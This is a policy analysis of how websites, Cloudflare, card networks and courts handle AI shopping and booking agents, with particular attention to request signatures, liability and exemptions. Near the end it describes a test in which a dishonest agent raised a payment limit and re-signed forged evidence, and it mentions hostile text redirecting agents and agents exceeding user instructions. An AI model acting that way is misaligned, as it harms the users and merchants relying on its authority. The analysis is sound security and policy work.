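Meta says that sites that block Muse turn away the customer behind it, according to Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, and how much this matters to a site depends on what the customer does next. Someone whose assistant can't reach her bank will probably open the bank's app herself rather than change banks. Someone who wants running shoes can buy them from another shop without noticing that the assistant skipped one. Banks can therefore refuse agents without losing much business.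 Most shops can't, though Amazon may be large enough to do so.

CHEQ, a company that sells protection against bots, cites an Adobe finding that visitors referred by AI to US retail sites were about 31% more likely than average to buy. This is weak evidence for Meta's argument, since many of those visitors may be people who clicked a link in a chatbot's answer rather than agents. CHEQ also reports that Akamai's security team has advised against blocking agents outright, even though Akamai sells tools for blocking them.

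Neely sees two ways to interpret the refusals. Yelp's rule might be a way to charge agents for access, or the web might be dividing into sites that accept agents and sites that don't. Either way, a signature would at most identify the agent that had paid or been approved.

### Cloudflare's defaults

A content delivery network such as Cloudflare can change the rules for many sites at once. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, 2026) puts Cloudflare's share at more than 20% of web domains. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian university research centre, puts it at 30% or more of the top 10,000 sites. Defaults matter because many owners never change them, as the DMARC records left at "none" for years suggest.

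In July 2026 Cloudflare sorted AI traffic into three main categories. "Search" covers crawlers that index a site to answer questions about it later. "Training" covers crawlers that collect text to train models. "Agent" covers software that acts for a person, usually in real time, including chatbots that fetch a page and assistants that control a browser.

From 15 September, new domains on Cloudflare block Training and Agent traffic by default on pages that display ads, but still allow Search traffic. eWeek's *Deadline Set* adds that the change applies to existing customers on the free plan who haven't adjusted their settings. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

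This default matters more to a news site or a recipe blog than to the airline, whose booking pages probably carry no ads of this kind. On pages with ads, the default refuses agents whether or not they sign their requests. According to Cloudflare's documentation, blocking a category blocks the verified bots in it, whose operators Cloudflare has vetted, along with additional unverified ones.

Cloudflare's policy comes closer to the rule that would encourage signing. Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default but treats verified bots as "allowable", meaning that a site's settings for the bot's category decide whether it gets in. An operator that wants to reach those sites therefore has a reason to become verified, which requires showing that it represents itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. Lee and Becker don't list a signature as a separate condition,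 so an agent could presumably qualify without one.

Cloudflare's signed agents programme is for agents that users direct, and it requires signatures. Cloudflare's 2025 announcement listed ChatGPT agent and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block, among its first members. A verified bot is one that its owner directs. Cloudflare therefore classes its browser rental service as a signed agent, but classes its URL Scanner, which runs on that service, as a verified bot with its own signature.

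Cloudflare gives the browsers it rents out a bot score of 1, so its customers can see that the traffic is automated even though it is signed. Signing therefore helps only on sites whose owners want to admit agents.

Cloudflare's default block on unverified bots can stop only the bots that Cloudflare detects. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one agent, and that agent was listed in its directory of verified bots. An operator might therefore conclude that it should keep its agent out of the directory.

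### Controls for individual agents

In November Cloudflare gave site owners finer controls over agents, announced in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). An owner can set a general policy for agents and a separate one for each of the leading personal assistants. The owner can allow an assistant, block it, or block it only on pages with ads, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a machine-written summary. A hotel could, for example, allow Muse and block Dots. It could also see how many requests each assistant sends, which pages it requests, and what response it gets.

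Customers of Cloudflare's account protection service can see which assistants log in to or sign up for which accounts. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, this view covers only logins and sign-ups, and requests from assistants that Cloudflare does not recognise appear as ordinary traffic.

These controls make it easy for a site to treat agents differently by name, which helps if it trusts some operators. But they don't set a general rule that any operator can meet by signing its requests. An unknown new assistant would fall under the site's general policy for agents or pass as an ordinary visitor.

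Cloudflare's proposed Trusted Agent Delegation coalition has a broader aim. In Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Bryan Becker argues that a cloud-hosted agent hides the user from the website, much as a VPN does. A site could once block a VPN and ask the visitor to switch it off. Rijo quotes Becker's argument that this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". Rijo also notes that the paper gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date when it might become the majority.

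Becker wants websites to be able to recognise a user who visits through an agent, serve her and hold her accountable as if she had visited directly. Becker also wants the agent and its operator to be accountable, because an agent can do things that no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once. The paper sets out four levels of user identity and mostly leaves aside agents that run on the user's own device.

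In making this argument, Cloudflare concedes that blocking all agents has limited prospects, only months after it made blocking them the default on pages with ads. The two positions are compatible, since a publisher may want to keep agents away from its articles but not from its subscription page. But so far the coalition has only described the problem and proposed taking it to standards bodies.

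Cloudflare could have a large effect if it later admitted only signed agents by default. Its sites make up more than 20% of domains. If they are as useful to operators, on average, as other sites, that share would exceed the signing thresholds of 4% and 7% in the earlier examples, but not the 40% threshold for agents in the user's own browser. The share of domains is a crude measure, though, because one airline's site matters more to a travel assistant than ten thousand hobby sites.

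### Should one company hold the list?

The same reach worries critics. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across a fifth of web domains "a deterrent with teeth", but the loss would be just as severe for an honest operator that Cloudflare had misjudged. Agent Community has already described Cloudflare's list as gatekeeping for the wider web.

Cloudflare answers that site owners make the decisions. They can override any default, and even customers on the free plan can choose their own settings for the three categories. Lee and Becker also promise to open up the verification process, make it more transparent, and give operators tools to check how Cloudflare describes them. Cloudflare's answer is reasonable for a company with a security team, but less convincing for a small site whose owner never opens the settings page, because Cloudflare in effect decides for that site.

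Cloudflare has a commercial interest in how websites treat agents. It sells websites tools to identify agents, refuse them or charge them for access (Cloudflare, *The Internet has a second audience*, 2026), and it sells developers a platform for running agents. In August, Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets that would give agents a way to pay and a verifiable identity. Some developers object to the company selling to both sides. This conflict of interest doesn't show that Cloudflare's rules are bad, and serving both sides may help the company understand both. But it could earn money when a site blocks agents and again when an operator pays to get past the block, so outsiders have good reason to want someone else to set the rules. Moving the work to a standards body would partly meet this concern, provided the standard also covered who may keep a list and how an operator can appeal.

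Large operators seem to have more influence over the rules. In July Cloudflare said that customers' blocks on training would apply to crawlers that combine search with training, such as those of Google, Apple and Microsoft. On the day the defaults took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation and a shared model with those three companies, which lets sites stay in search results while refusing training. The arrangement concerns crawlers and may well suit website owners, but few start-ups could expect to negotiate their own access terms with Cloudflare.

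Lee and Becker acknowledge that trust of this kind may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They suggest private rate limiting, the idea behind the anonymous tokens that Cloudflare and Mozilla are developing. They also propose a way for trusted platforms to pass on the name of the operator behind a request, so that a site can accept one customer of a shared platform without accepting all of them. A shared list could even help small operators, since applying once to Cloudflare is easier than making separate agreements with thousands of sites. However, a single rejection shuts an operator out of all those sites.

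Antitrust law would probably treat Cloudflare's own defaults and a joint policy differently. US courts are generally more suspicious of competitors who agree to shut someone out than of a company that sets its own terms, unless that company dominates its market. Cloudflare's share of the websites that use a service like its own must be higher than its 20% share of all domains, because many websites use no such service. If the coalition's members compete with one another and agree to refuse operators that don't meet their standard, a rejected operator could complain of a boycott. An open standard that any operator can meet, with each site free to decide whether to require it, would be much easier to defend. Amazon could face a different complaint, because it has its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other companies' sites.

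EFF, a US digital rights group, makes a wider objection, arguing that publishers and large technology companies are threatening open access to the web. Its examples of who benefits from automated access include journalists who investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive, and tools that find shoppers the best price. A shop has a good commercial reason to refuse a price comparison tool, and a signature would make that tool easier to single out. This is a strong argument against requiring signatures for public pages, but a weaker one when an agent asks to change a booking or move money, because those actions affect a particular customer's account.

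### What the law lets a site refuse

The main US case on shopping agents is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its user. Slashdot reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud in November 2025 and won a court order against the agent in March 2026. Amazon argues that the agent breaks its access rules and puts customers' data at risk. Perplexity replies that it acts with its users' permission. InternetUA reports that a federal appeals court lifted the order in August 2026 and that the main dispute was still unresolved in November.

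On 5 August, Techdirt, a technology news site, discussed what appears to be the same ruling. By its account, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a person, not an agent, "accesses" a website under the federal hacking law, and the hard question is which person.

The answer may depend on where the agent runs. If it runs in a browser on the traveller's own computer, she has a good claim to be the person accessing the site, through an account the airline gave her. If it runs in the operator's data centre, the operator looks more like the person responsible, and the traveller's permission might not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court ruled against a company that kept using Facebook accounts, with their holders' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop.

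Lifting the order did not oblige Amazon to serve Comet. A site can still block an agent by technical means, or set conditions in its terms as United and eBay have done. The lawsuit concerns what a site can do about an operator that gets in anyway. A site that can't sue has to rely on detection, so an operator that evades detection can ignore the site's rule and has less reason to sign. If courts penalized disguised access, operators would have more reason to sign even where detection is poor, provided the site admitted signed agents.

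### Duties to identify an agent

Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people who may not realise they are dealing with a machine. California forbids using a bot to deceive someone online about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. If an AI system interacts directly with people, the EU's AI Act requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The EU rule might apply if the traveller's assistant chatted with an airline employee. But when the assistant sends a request to the airline's server, there is no one to mislead, so neither law seems to require it to identify itself.

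The US law on ticket bots, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, is a closer model. It makes it illegal to get around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits for public events. The law protects only controls that sellers have chosen to impose, and it doesn't require buyers to carry proof of identity.

A similar law for agents could forbid operators from disguising an agent to evade a site's signature requirement. Sites could still accept unsigned agents, and nobody would have to decide in advance which agents need proof for which actions. The legal duties that *How to Count AIs* favours would also cover operators that deal only with careless sites. But those duties would require lawmakers to define an agent precisely enough to distinguish it from a browser that fills in forms, whereas a rule against evading controls could leave much of that definition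 to each site.

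## Payment networks and liability for agent purchases

Card networks could require proof from agents without waiting for lawmakers, or for thousands of websites to decide separately. Visa and Mastercard connect the bank that issued a customer's card (the issuer) with the bank that handles a merchant's card payments (the acquirer). Visa publishes rules that bind the banks in its system, and merchants agree to the rules that apply to them through contracts with their acquirers. When a customer disputes a purchase, the networks have a large say in who bears the loss. American Banker's *Mastercard accelerates AI shopping ahead of the holidays* reports that analysts at Jefferies expect the networks to build trust in agents by registering them and setting rules for liability.

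### One fee, three schemes

Suppose the airline accepts agents, and the traveller's assistant has to pay the $120 change fee with her card.

Before a purchase with a Visa card, Visa vets the agent and gives it a signing key, VentureBeat reports. When the traveller adds her card to the assistant, Visa creates a payment token, a substitute card number that only this agent can use. She also sets up a passkey, a key on her phone that she unlocks with her fingerprint or face, and uses it to approve her instruction to the assistant.

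On the airline's website, the assistant identifies itself through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes three signed parts. One shows that Visa has approved the agent, another links the agent to a customer the airline may already know, and the third contains a fingerprint of the payment details. The airline's main task is to check the agent's signature, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The assistant then hands over the token, and the issuer approves or declines the payment. Cloudflare's *Agentic Commerce* adds that the network checks the merchant and the amount.

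The airline can accept payment without checking any of those signatures, because Visa lets agents enter the payment details in a merchant's guest checkout or an ordinary web form, as a person would.

Mastercard's Agent Pay registers and verifies agents before they may transact on the network, according to Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce*, and its tokens tie an agent to a particular user. In New Zealand's first such payment, an agent bought cinema tickets with a Westpac debit card. Mastercard says the issuer, the acquirer and the cinema could all see that an agent had paid.

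The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes furthest in showing the merchant what the user allowed. Google began it and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the traveller can approve a purchase in advance:

1. The assistant drafts two mandates, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay. They contain her limits and the agent's public key, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
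2. A screen run by conventional software, with no language model involved, shows her the mandates, and she signs them.
3. The airline sends the assistant a signed offer to move this booking to Thursday for $120.
4. The assistant signs final versions of both mandates, tied to that exact offer, and attaches the relevant parts of the ones she signed.
5. The company that holds her payment details, such as her bank, compares the payment with her limits and releases a credential for it.
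6. The airline confirms that the offer is the one it made and that it falls within her limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this purchase.

If she is available at the time, she can approve the final offer herself.

| Scheme | What the traveller approves | What the agent presents | What the airline can check | What the issuer or network checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
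| Visa | An instruction, with her passkey | A signed request and a token for this agent | Whether Visa approved the agent | The token, the merchant and the amount |
| Mastercard | Permissions and limits for the agent | A signed request and a token for this agent | Whether Mastercard registered the agent | The token and the agent it belongs to |
| AP2 | Two mandates | Her mandates and its own final versions | Whether the purchase is within her limits | Whether the payment is within her limits |

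AP2 forbids a merchant to complete a sale if the checkout mandate is missing or invalid. This rule binds only merchants that have adopted AP2, and it doesn't stop them from also selling through an ordinary checkout. AP2 also lets merchants rely on a list of trusted agent providers in place of the user's own credential. An airline that did so would seem to be relying on the provider's claim about what the traveller approved.

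### Who pays when the traveller objects

If the traveller disputes the fee, her bank may start a chargeback, crediting her account and recovering the money from the acquirer, which takes it from the airline. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight disputes, says in its guide *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) that who ends up paying depends on what she claims and how the agent paid.

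| Her claim | The agent typed in her card number | The agent used an authenticated network token |
|---|---|---|
| "I never authorized this" | The airline usually pays | The issuer usually pays |
| "My agent bought the wrong thing" | The airline pays, unless it shows that the order matched her instructions | The same |

Worldpay, a payment processor, agrees that the issuer carries the fraud risk when the agent authenticates properly, but calls cases short of fraud "murkier". The token and the authentication shift the loss to the issuer, and Chargeflow notes that an agent's signature alone does not. An airline that checks the signature may keep some fraudsters out, but checking doesn't reduce its liability under the rules.

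Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. Read literally, this would defeat a claim that the agent exceeded her instructions. However, the rules include no procedure for such disputes, and Chargeflow notes that Visa hasn't told issuers how much weight to give the clause. The newsletter TinyFish finds that neither network's public dispute guide has a reason code for agent purchases or a field for what the user's mandate said. AP2's signed mandates and receipts would be good evidence in such a dispute, but AP2 does not cover the dispute process.

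In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. This could lead users to prefer registered agents. In the announcement, American Express didn't say whether merchants would have to bear any of the cost.

US law doesn't settle the matter either. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the law on disputes between users and their banks as largely settled. Someone who gives an agent her debit card details has presumably authorized what it does with them, even if it oversteps. Credit card law lets her dispute charges for goods that she didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. FBT Gibbons is less sure about debit cards, because the rules date from a time when a customer either had authorized a payment or hadn't.

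Neither firm finds a clear rule for recovering money from the agent's operator. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

### Optional, rewarded or required

Visa requires credentials from agent providers that join its programme. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April. Under the October edition of Visa's rules, a provider must obtain the cardholder's consent, verify her identity, buy only within her criteria and pay with the token. It must also keep the order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider from the programme. As of April 2026, Mastercard's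 public transaction rules didn't mention agents. Mastercard sets its conditions through Agent Pay instead.

The credentials seem to be optional for merchants. Mastercard says merchants can decide where and how they take part. Visa offers merchants in Canada incentives for using tokens and sending better data, but those apply to online sales in general. Neither network appears to have published a rule requiring merchants to refuse an agent that types in a card number.

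Fraud losses alone would rarely lead a merchant to refuse unsigned agents voluntarily. Suppose a shop earns $40 on a $200 pair of shoes, and each dispute it loses costs it the $160 it paid for the shoes plus a $20 fee. Even if the shop bears every loss, it makes money on unsigned agents until about 18% of their orders end in lost disputes. With the same fee, a shop that earns $4 on a $200 gift card breaks even at about 1.8%.

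Visa's monitoring of merchants adds some pressure. In the US and several other regions, a merchant breaches Visa's limit when fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of its online Visa sales and number at least 1,500 in a month. In an example from Chargeflow, customers dispute 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders. If agents placed 20% of its orders and customers disputed 6% of those, the overall rate would rise to 1.68%. Visa's formula counts cases differently, but a large shoe shop could hit the limit long before it lost money on agents' orders.

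Card issuers are better placed to refuse, because a merchant can't complete a card payment that the issuer declines. Goodwin notes that banks may restrict or forbid the use of their cards by agents. Some already stop agents unintentionally. FBT Gibbons explains that 3-D Secure, which many banks use to authenticate online purchases, can compare up to 150 pieces of data about the device and its user. A purchase from a data centre, with no typing or scrolling, looks suspicious, so the bank sends a code by text message. If the cardholder isn't there to enter it, the payment fails. An agent with an approved token may avoid this check, which gives its operator a reason to register. Visa says that every purchase in Agentic Ready, its programme for testing such payments with banks, used a passkey.

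The published figures mostly show how many cards agents could use, and give little information about how often agents pay. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Mastercard's chief executive announced the network's first agent transaction in autumn 2025 and planned to enable all US issuers that November. In Glenbrook's *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce*, Mastercard says it has enabled all its European issuers at the network level. Trendflows' unsigned blog post *When Your AI Agent Picks Up the Tab* mentions hundreds of purchases in a closed Visa pilot. Neither network seems to have published a running total. In July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* still described the AP2 protocol as being in early pilots.

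Two launches in November may increase the numbers. OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. It pays with tokens, and the user approves each purchase with a biometric check. If the merchant, items, amount or delivery details change, the user must approve the purchase again. OpenAI is offering the wallet first to US subscribers to its Pro plan. PayPal's terms for a virtual card that agents can use took effect on 23 November, according to PYMNTS's *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

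### How the US moved to chip cards

Payment networks have used liability to force a change of technology before. A card's magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each purchase. Until October 2015, US issuers generally bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit card in a shop. From 1 October, the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted chips. If the issuer had provided a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the acquirer (the shop's bank) became liable and usually passed the cost to the shop. If the issuer had not provided a chip card, it still bore the loss.

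Visa announced the change in August 2011, and from 2012 it offered to waive an annual security check for merchants if most of their transactions came from chip-capable terminals. By Visa's count, 392,000 US merchant locations accepted chip cards in September 2015. By mid-2019, 3.7 million did, about 80% of storefronts, which implies a share of only 8% or 9% just before the deadline. Four years' notice and the waiver had evidently not been enough for most shops. But some had bought readers and were waiting for certification, so not all of the later growth was a response to new losses.

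Browsers and mailbox providers waited until most traffic carried proof before acting against traffic that didn't, whereas the card networks shifted liability when fewer than one shop in ten was ready for chip cards. The networks could act that early because customers could still swipe the magnetic stripe. Shifting liability doesn't block purchases that lack proof, so it can begin while few requests are signed. The networks could do the same for agent purchases years before any airline could refuse unsigned ones without losing too many sales.

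The change was still costly for merchants. Some sued the networks in 2016, alleging that they had conspired to shift liability on the same day. That year Visa also stopped issuers from charging back counterfeit purchases of less than $25. Petrol stations got five and a half years longer than shops to comply at their pumps. The networks had set October 2017 as the date for pumps, but in late 2016 they postponed it to October 2020, and during the pandemic they postponed it again to April 2021. Visa explained that chip equipment for pumps was in short supply, and that some stations would have to replace whole pumps and break up concrete.

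Visa reported that counterfeit fraud losses at merchants that had upgraded to chip readers were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. But total card fraud rose from 2015 to 2016, according to Federal Reserve figures. In-person fraud fell from about $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while fraud in remote purchases, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so not all of that increase came from thieves who had given up on counterfeiting. But chips don't protect purchases where the shop never sees the card, so stolen card numbers remained as useful online as before.

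A chip shows that the card is genuine, but the person holding it may have stolen it. Visa's US liability shift covered counterfeit cards but not lost or stolen ones, so it pushed shops to authenticate the card without making them check that the buyer was entitled to use it.

### Where agents differ from chip cards

A code on a card's magnetic stripe shows that the card has a chip, so the terminal and the payment network can detect when a shop fails to use it. An agent's purchase has no such marker unless the agent adds one. If an agent logs in as a traveller and pays with the card stored in her airline account, as a Travel Weekly reporter's agent did at Southwest, the purchase looks to the network like any other customer purchase. The network can't apply a special rule to agent purchases it can't identify, and the airline may not be able to identify them either.

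A liability shift would also have less force against online merchants, because they already bear the fraud losses on most purchases where nobody authenticated the buyer. The networks can offer to relieve merchants of those losses, as they do for authenticated tokens, but merchants have no new loss to fear. Operators would face a new loss because, according to Chargeflow, they have no chargeback liability under network rules. Visa could impose that liability on registered providers, but unless issuers or merchants stopped unregistered agents, the rule would drive operators away from the credentials it was meant to promote and toward typing in card numbers. A law like the one the New York attorney's view suggests could reach both registered and unregistered operators.

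Agents can also pay without cards. Coinbase's x402 lets a website ask an agent for payment and receive stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, within the same exchange of messages. FBT Gibbons stresses that these payments settle instantly and give the buyer no right to a chargeback. A merchant tired of disputes might welcome that, but the traveller would have good reason to prefer her card. The card networks are also expanding into other ways for agents to pay. Mastercard's version of Agent Pay for payments between machines covers stablecoins, and Visa (2026) has written a card specification for the Machine Payments Protocol from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo. The networks could require agents to identify themselves there too, but they can't enforce that requirement by threatening chargebacks on payments that don't allow them.

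Rival standards are probably a temporary obstacle. Chip readers all followed one specification, EMV, but a merchant that wants to sell to agents today faces Visa's and Mastercard's schemes, Google's AP2, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. The FIDO Alliance is developing common specifications from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard, in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. In April 2026, Visa announced a single connection for several networks and protocols, which was then in a pilot (Visa, 2026). Mastercard says that protocols and rules for millions of merchants of all sizes still need work. Until the standards settle, a deadline like the 2015 one for chip readers would force merchants to guess which system to install.

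Payment rules also can't cover actions that involve no payment. If the airline waives the change fee, the assistant can move the traveller to the wrong flight, give up her seat or cancel the booking without the request passing through a card network. The Trusted Agent Protocol can identify an agent by its signature even when it is only browsing, so the airline could ask for that signature on any page. But AP2's mandates, which would show what the traveller allowed, cover only purchases.

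## Exemptions, and what partial adoption would leave exposed

Cancellations and free flight changes don't go through a card network, so an airline that wanted to protect those actions would need its own rule against unsigned agents. That rule would probably have exemptions, as Google's does for low-volume mail and Chrome's does for devices on a home network. Exemptions spare people and programs that can't reasonably supply proof, but an attacker who can pass for someone exempt can use them too.

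### Low volumes and read-only requests

Cloudflare thinks identification suits search engines and cloud platforms, which send millions of requests. It wants anonymity for sources that each send only a few, such as people, researchers taking measurements, and AI assistants. Under a low-volume exemption, a hobbyist who runs one agent for his family wouldn't have to manage keys. Engineers haven't agreed that such an agent is a bot. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) lists as an open question whether the definition of a bot should depend on the rate of requests or on a link to a particular person. It also records a claim from an IETF meeting that authentication would favour organisations that already have ample resources.

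But an unsigned request doesn't identify its operator, so the airline can't reliably count each operator's requests. A large operator could spread its requests over thousands of IP addresses. Anonymous credentials like those Mozilla proposes would only partly solve this. Rescorla and Barnes, whose draft would let websites set lower limits for low-traffic bots, concede that one bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap.

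The airline could count requests per customer account instead, which would limit flooding. It would not prevent a single expensive mistake, since one request is enough to buy the $2,400 business-class seat.

Reading a timetable changes nothing, so a service could let unsigned agents read and demand a signature only when they act. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells bot protection, recommends setting rules for parts of a site. Such rules would probably let agents read catalogue pages but not use the checkout. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that websites publish a file stating which interactions they permit. Agents would need no credentials, but the file would restrain only agents that comply with it.

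The airline would have to carefully define what counts as reading. An agent that opens the traveller's booking is only reading, but it might learn her passport number. If choosing a seat holds it for fifteen minutes, an agent that never pays can keep seats from paying customers. Some sites don't want bots to see their prices, according to Nottingham. The exemption therefore works best for public pages that the owner doesn't mind anyone copying.

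### Agents on the user's own device

One argument for exempting an agent in the traveller's browser is that it is her tool. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026) describes a user agent, such as a browser, as serving its user and no other party. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that an AI agent built into the browser acts as the user and clicks the same buttons she would. An article in JOLT Digest, from Harvard's technology law journal, proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out a user's task has her access rights. The platform would then have to show that a particular visit served the AI provider's own interests. There are practical reasons too, since the airline can't reliably recognise these agents and operators can't easily keep keys safe on customers' laptops.

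This would be a very large exemption, because an operator that didn't want to sign could move its agent from its data centre into the customer's browser. If a model in the data centre made the decisions and the browser only did the clicking, the airline would have to decide where the agent was running. An agent on the traveller's device also works with her login, so it can do at least as much damage as one in the cloud. She may be entitled to use it, but the airline still wouldn't know whether she allowed this change.

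### Accessibility tools, archives and researchers

A customer who can't use the airline's seat map may rely on an agent to choose a seat. EFF (2026) warns that cryptographic identification of bots would effectively let website operators veto accessibility tools, and Nottingham records a similar concern. No technical test separates such a tool from a general assistant, because both read pages and fill in forms. If the airline accepted a label identifying an agent as an accessibility tool, any agent could use it. If it demanded evidence, customers would have to disclose a disability to change a flight. The airline could avoid both problems by offering every customer another way to confirm a request, without asking why they need it.

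Archives and researchers mostly need public pages. EFF cites Internet Archive staff, who say Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles preserved there. Archives could sign their requests, and a draft charter for the IETF's Web Bot Auth group lists them among the intended clients. EFF worries more that websites will admit only approved bots and charge for approval, and an exemption from signing wouldn't prevent that. Some researchers have a stronger reason to stay unsigned, because a website that recognises a tool used to investigate price discrimination can show it different prices.

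An exemption for archives can also help companies that a website refuses. As publishers block AI companies' crawlers, public archives are becoming those companies' easiest source of training text, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, have opted out of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that AI companies use for training. The archives thus lose material because of how others use their copies. This matters little for bookings, because archives don't need to change them.

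### Internal networks and grace periods

Companies also let outside services run programs on their sites, for example to check that a site works or to look for security holes. Nottingham writes that sites admit such programs by IP address, a special header, or other improvised means. A company might also exempt its internal network, because it controls the machines there. An intruder who took over one of those machines could then send unsigned requests from it, and anyone who learned the special header could copy it. But the company already knows who runs these programs, so it could get them to sign their requests before it asked strangers to, and then drop the exemption.

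A grace period gives honest operators time to set up their keys. Google phased in its mail rules over several months, and US shops had four years to prepare for chip cards. Attackers can use the extra time too, so the grace period should end on the same date for everyone. If each new operator got 90 days from its first request, an attacker could start again under a new web address every 90 days.

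Servers also need some permanent leniency for outages. If an operator's website goes down, servers can't refresh its keys, and Meunier and Major forbid them to discard the copies they hold just because a refresh failed. Otherwise, one outage could lock out all of the operator's agents.

### Where blocked attempts go

A rule protects only the services that adopt it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose attackers make 100 harmful attempts through unsigned agents, spread evenly over ten services, and every attempt succeeds unless a service refuses it. Seven of the ten then refuse unsigned agents. If the attackers stay put, 70 attempts fail and 30 land. If half of the 70 blocked attempts move to the other three services, 65 land. More generally, if a share q of the attempts is aimed at services that refuse, and a share m of the blocked attempts moves elsewhere, the share that lands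 is

1 − q(1 − m).

| Services that refuse | Attempts that land if none move | Attempts that land if half of those blocked move | Attempts per open service if half move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 75 | 15 |
| 7 | 30 | 65 | about 22 |
| 9 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | No open services |

Total harm falls as more services refuse, but each remaining service suffers more. With seven refusing, each of the other three faces about 22 attempts instead of 10, which gives it a stronger reason to refuse. In the earlier model, a service that earns 100 from legitimate agents and could avoid harm of 40 would wait until operators signed 60% of that business. If the harm grew in proportion to the attempts, to about 87, the service would wait only until they signed 13%. Displacement could therefore speed up the spread of refusal while increasing the harm to services that are slow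 to adopt it, which are likely to include small services with no staff to set up the checks.

How many attempts would move to services that still accept unsigned requests depends on what the attacker wants. A thief with a stolen card can try any shop, but someone who wants a traveller's frequent-flyer miles has to attack the airline that holds them. Nobody seems to have measured this displacement for agents. The shift from crawling publishers' sites to using archives is an example of displacement, though it involves copying text rather than fraud. The rise in online card fraud after US shops adopted chip readers may be another.

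Attackers would have plenty of open services to choose from, though many may offer nothing worth stealing. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports that a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, which offer tools to AI agents, found none with authentication.

Blocked attackers can also keep targeting the same service by using an exemption, imitating a customer, or signing with their own key. Prosopo expects the makers of ticket-scalping and scraping tools to keep imitating people. If 15 of the 35 attempts that didn't move elsewhere got through in one of these ways, 80 of the original 100 would succeed.

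### What universal signing would fix

If every agent signed its requests and every service refused unsigned ones, an attacker could no longer pose as a known operator without that operator's key. Services could trace each request to a web address and block that address, though a blocked operator could set up another.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a test of signatures in a simulated claim for medical costs. A patient's agent passes the claim to a hospital's agent, which passes it to an insurer's agent. The signature check rejected all 100 requests that the researchers sent under a false sender's name. Every request repeated the same attack, so the result shows only that the check stops that attack consistently.

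In a separate test, a dishonest participant with valid keys succeeded. The hospital's agent raised the payment limit from €120 to €9,000, rebuilt the evidence that was supposed to protect the limit, and signed the request with its own key. The request passed every check, including the insurer's. Universal signing would likewise admit a malicious operator that signed correctly. An honest operator can also change, as in Prosopo's example of an agent that behaves well for six months and then acts differently because its owner has a new business model.

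A signature also doesn't stop hostile text from misleading a legitimate agent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that such text can alter an agent's behaviour after an authorization check has succeeded. The operator's key and the permission are genuine, but the agent now follows someone else's instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models as particularly vulnerable, because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

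If a user grants an agent too much authority, the agent can misuse it while every signature remains valid. The unconfirmed Axios report about agents in bank accounts may describe such cases. An agent that works with a customer's full login can usually do whatever the customer can do, even if she asked it to do much less.

A thief with a stolen key can also produce valid signatures. There seems to be no public report yet of anyone stealing an AI agent's signing key. But if a certificate authority like eMudhra can mishandle its keys, agent operators probably will too.

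### When one agent hands a task to another

Suppose the traveller's assistant passes her request to a rebooking agent at trips.example, and that agent contacts the airline. The signature shows that the request came from trips.example, but not that the assistant asked for the change or that the traveller allowed it.

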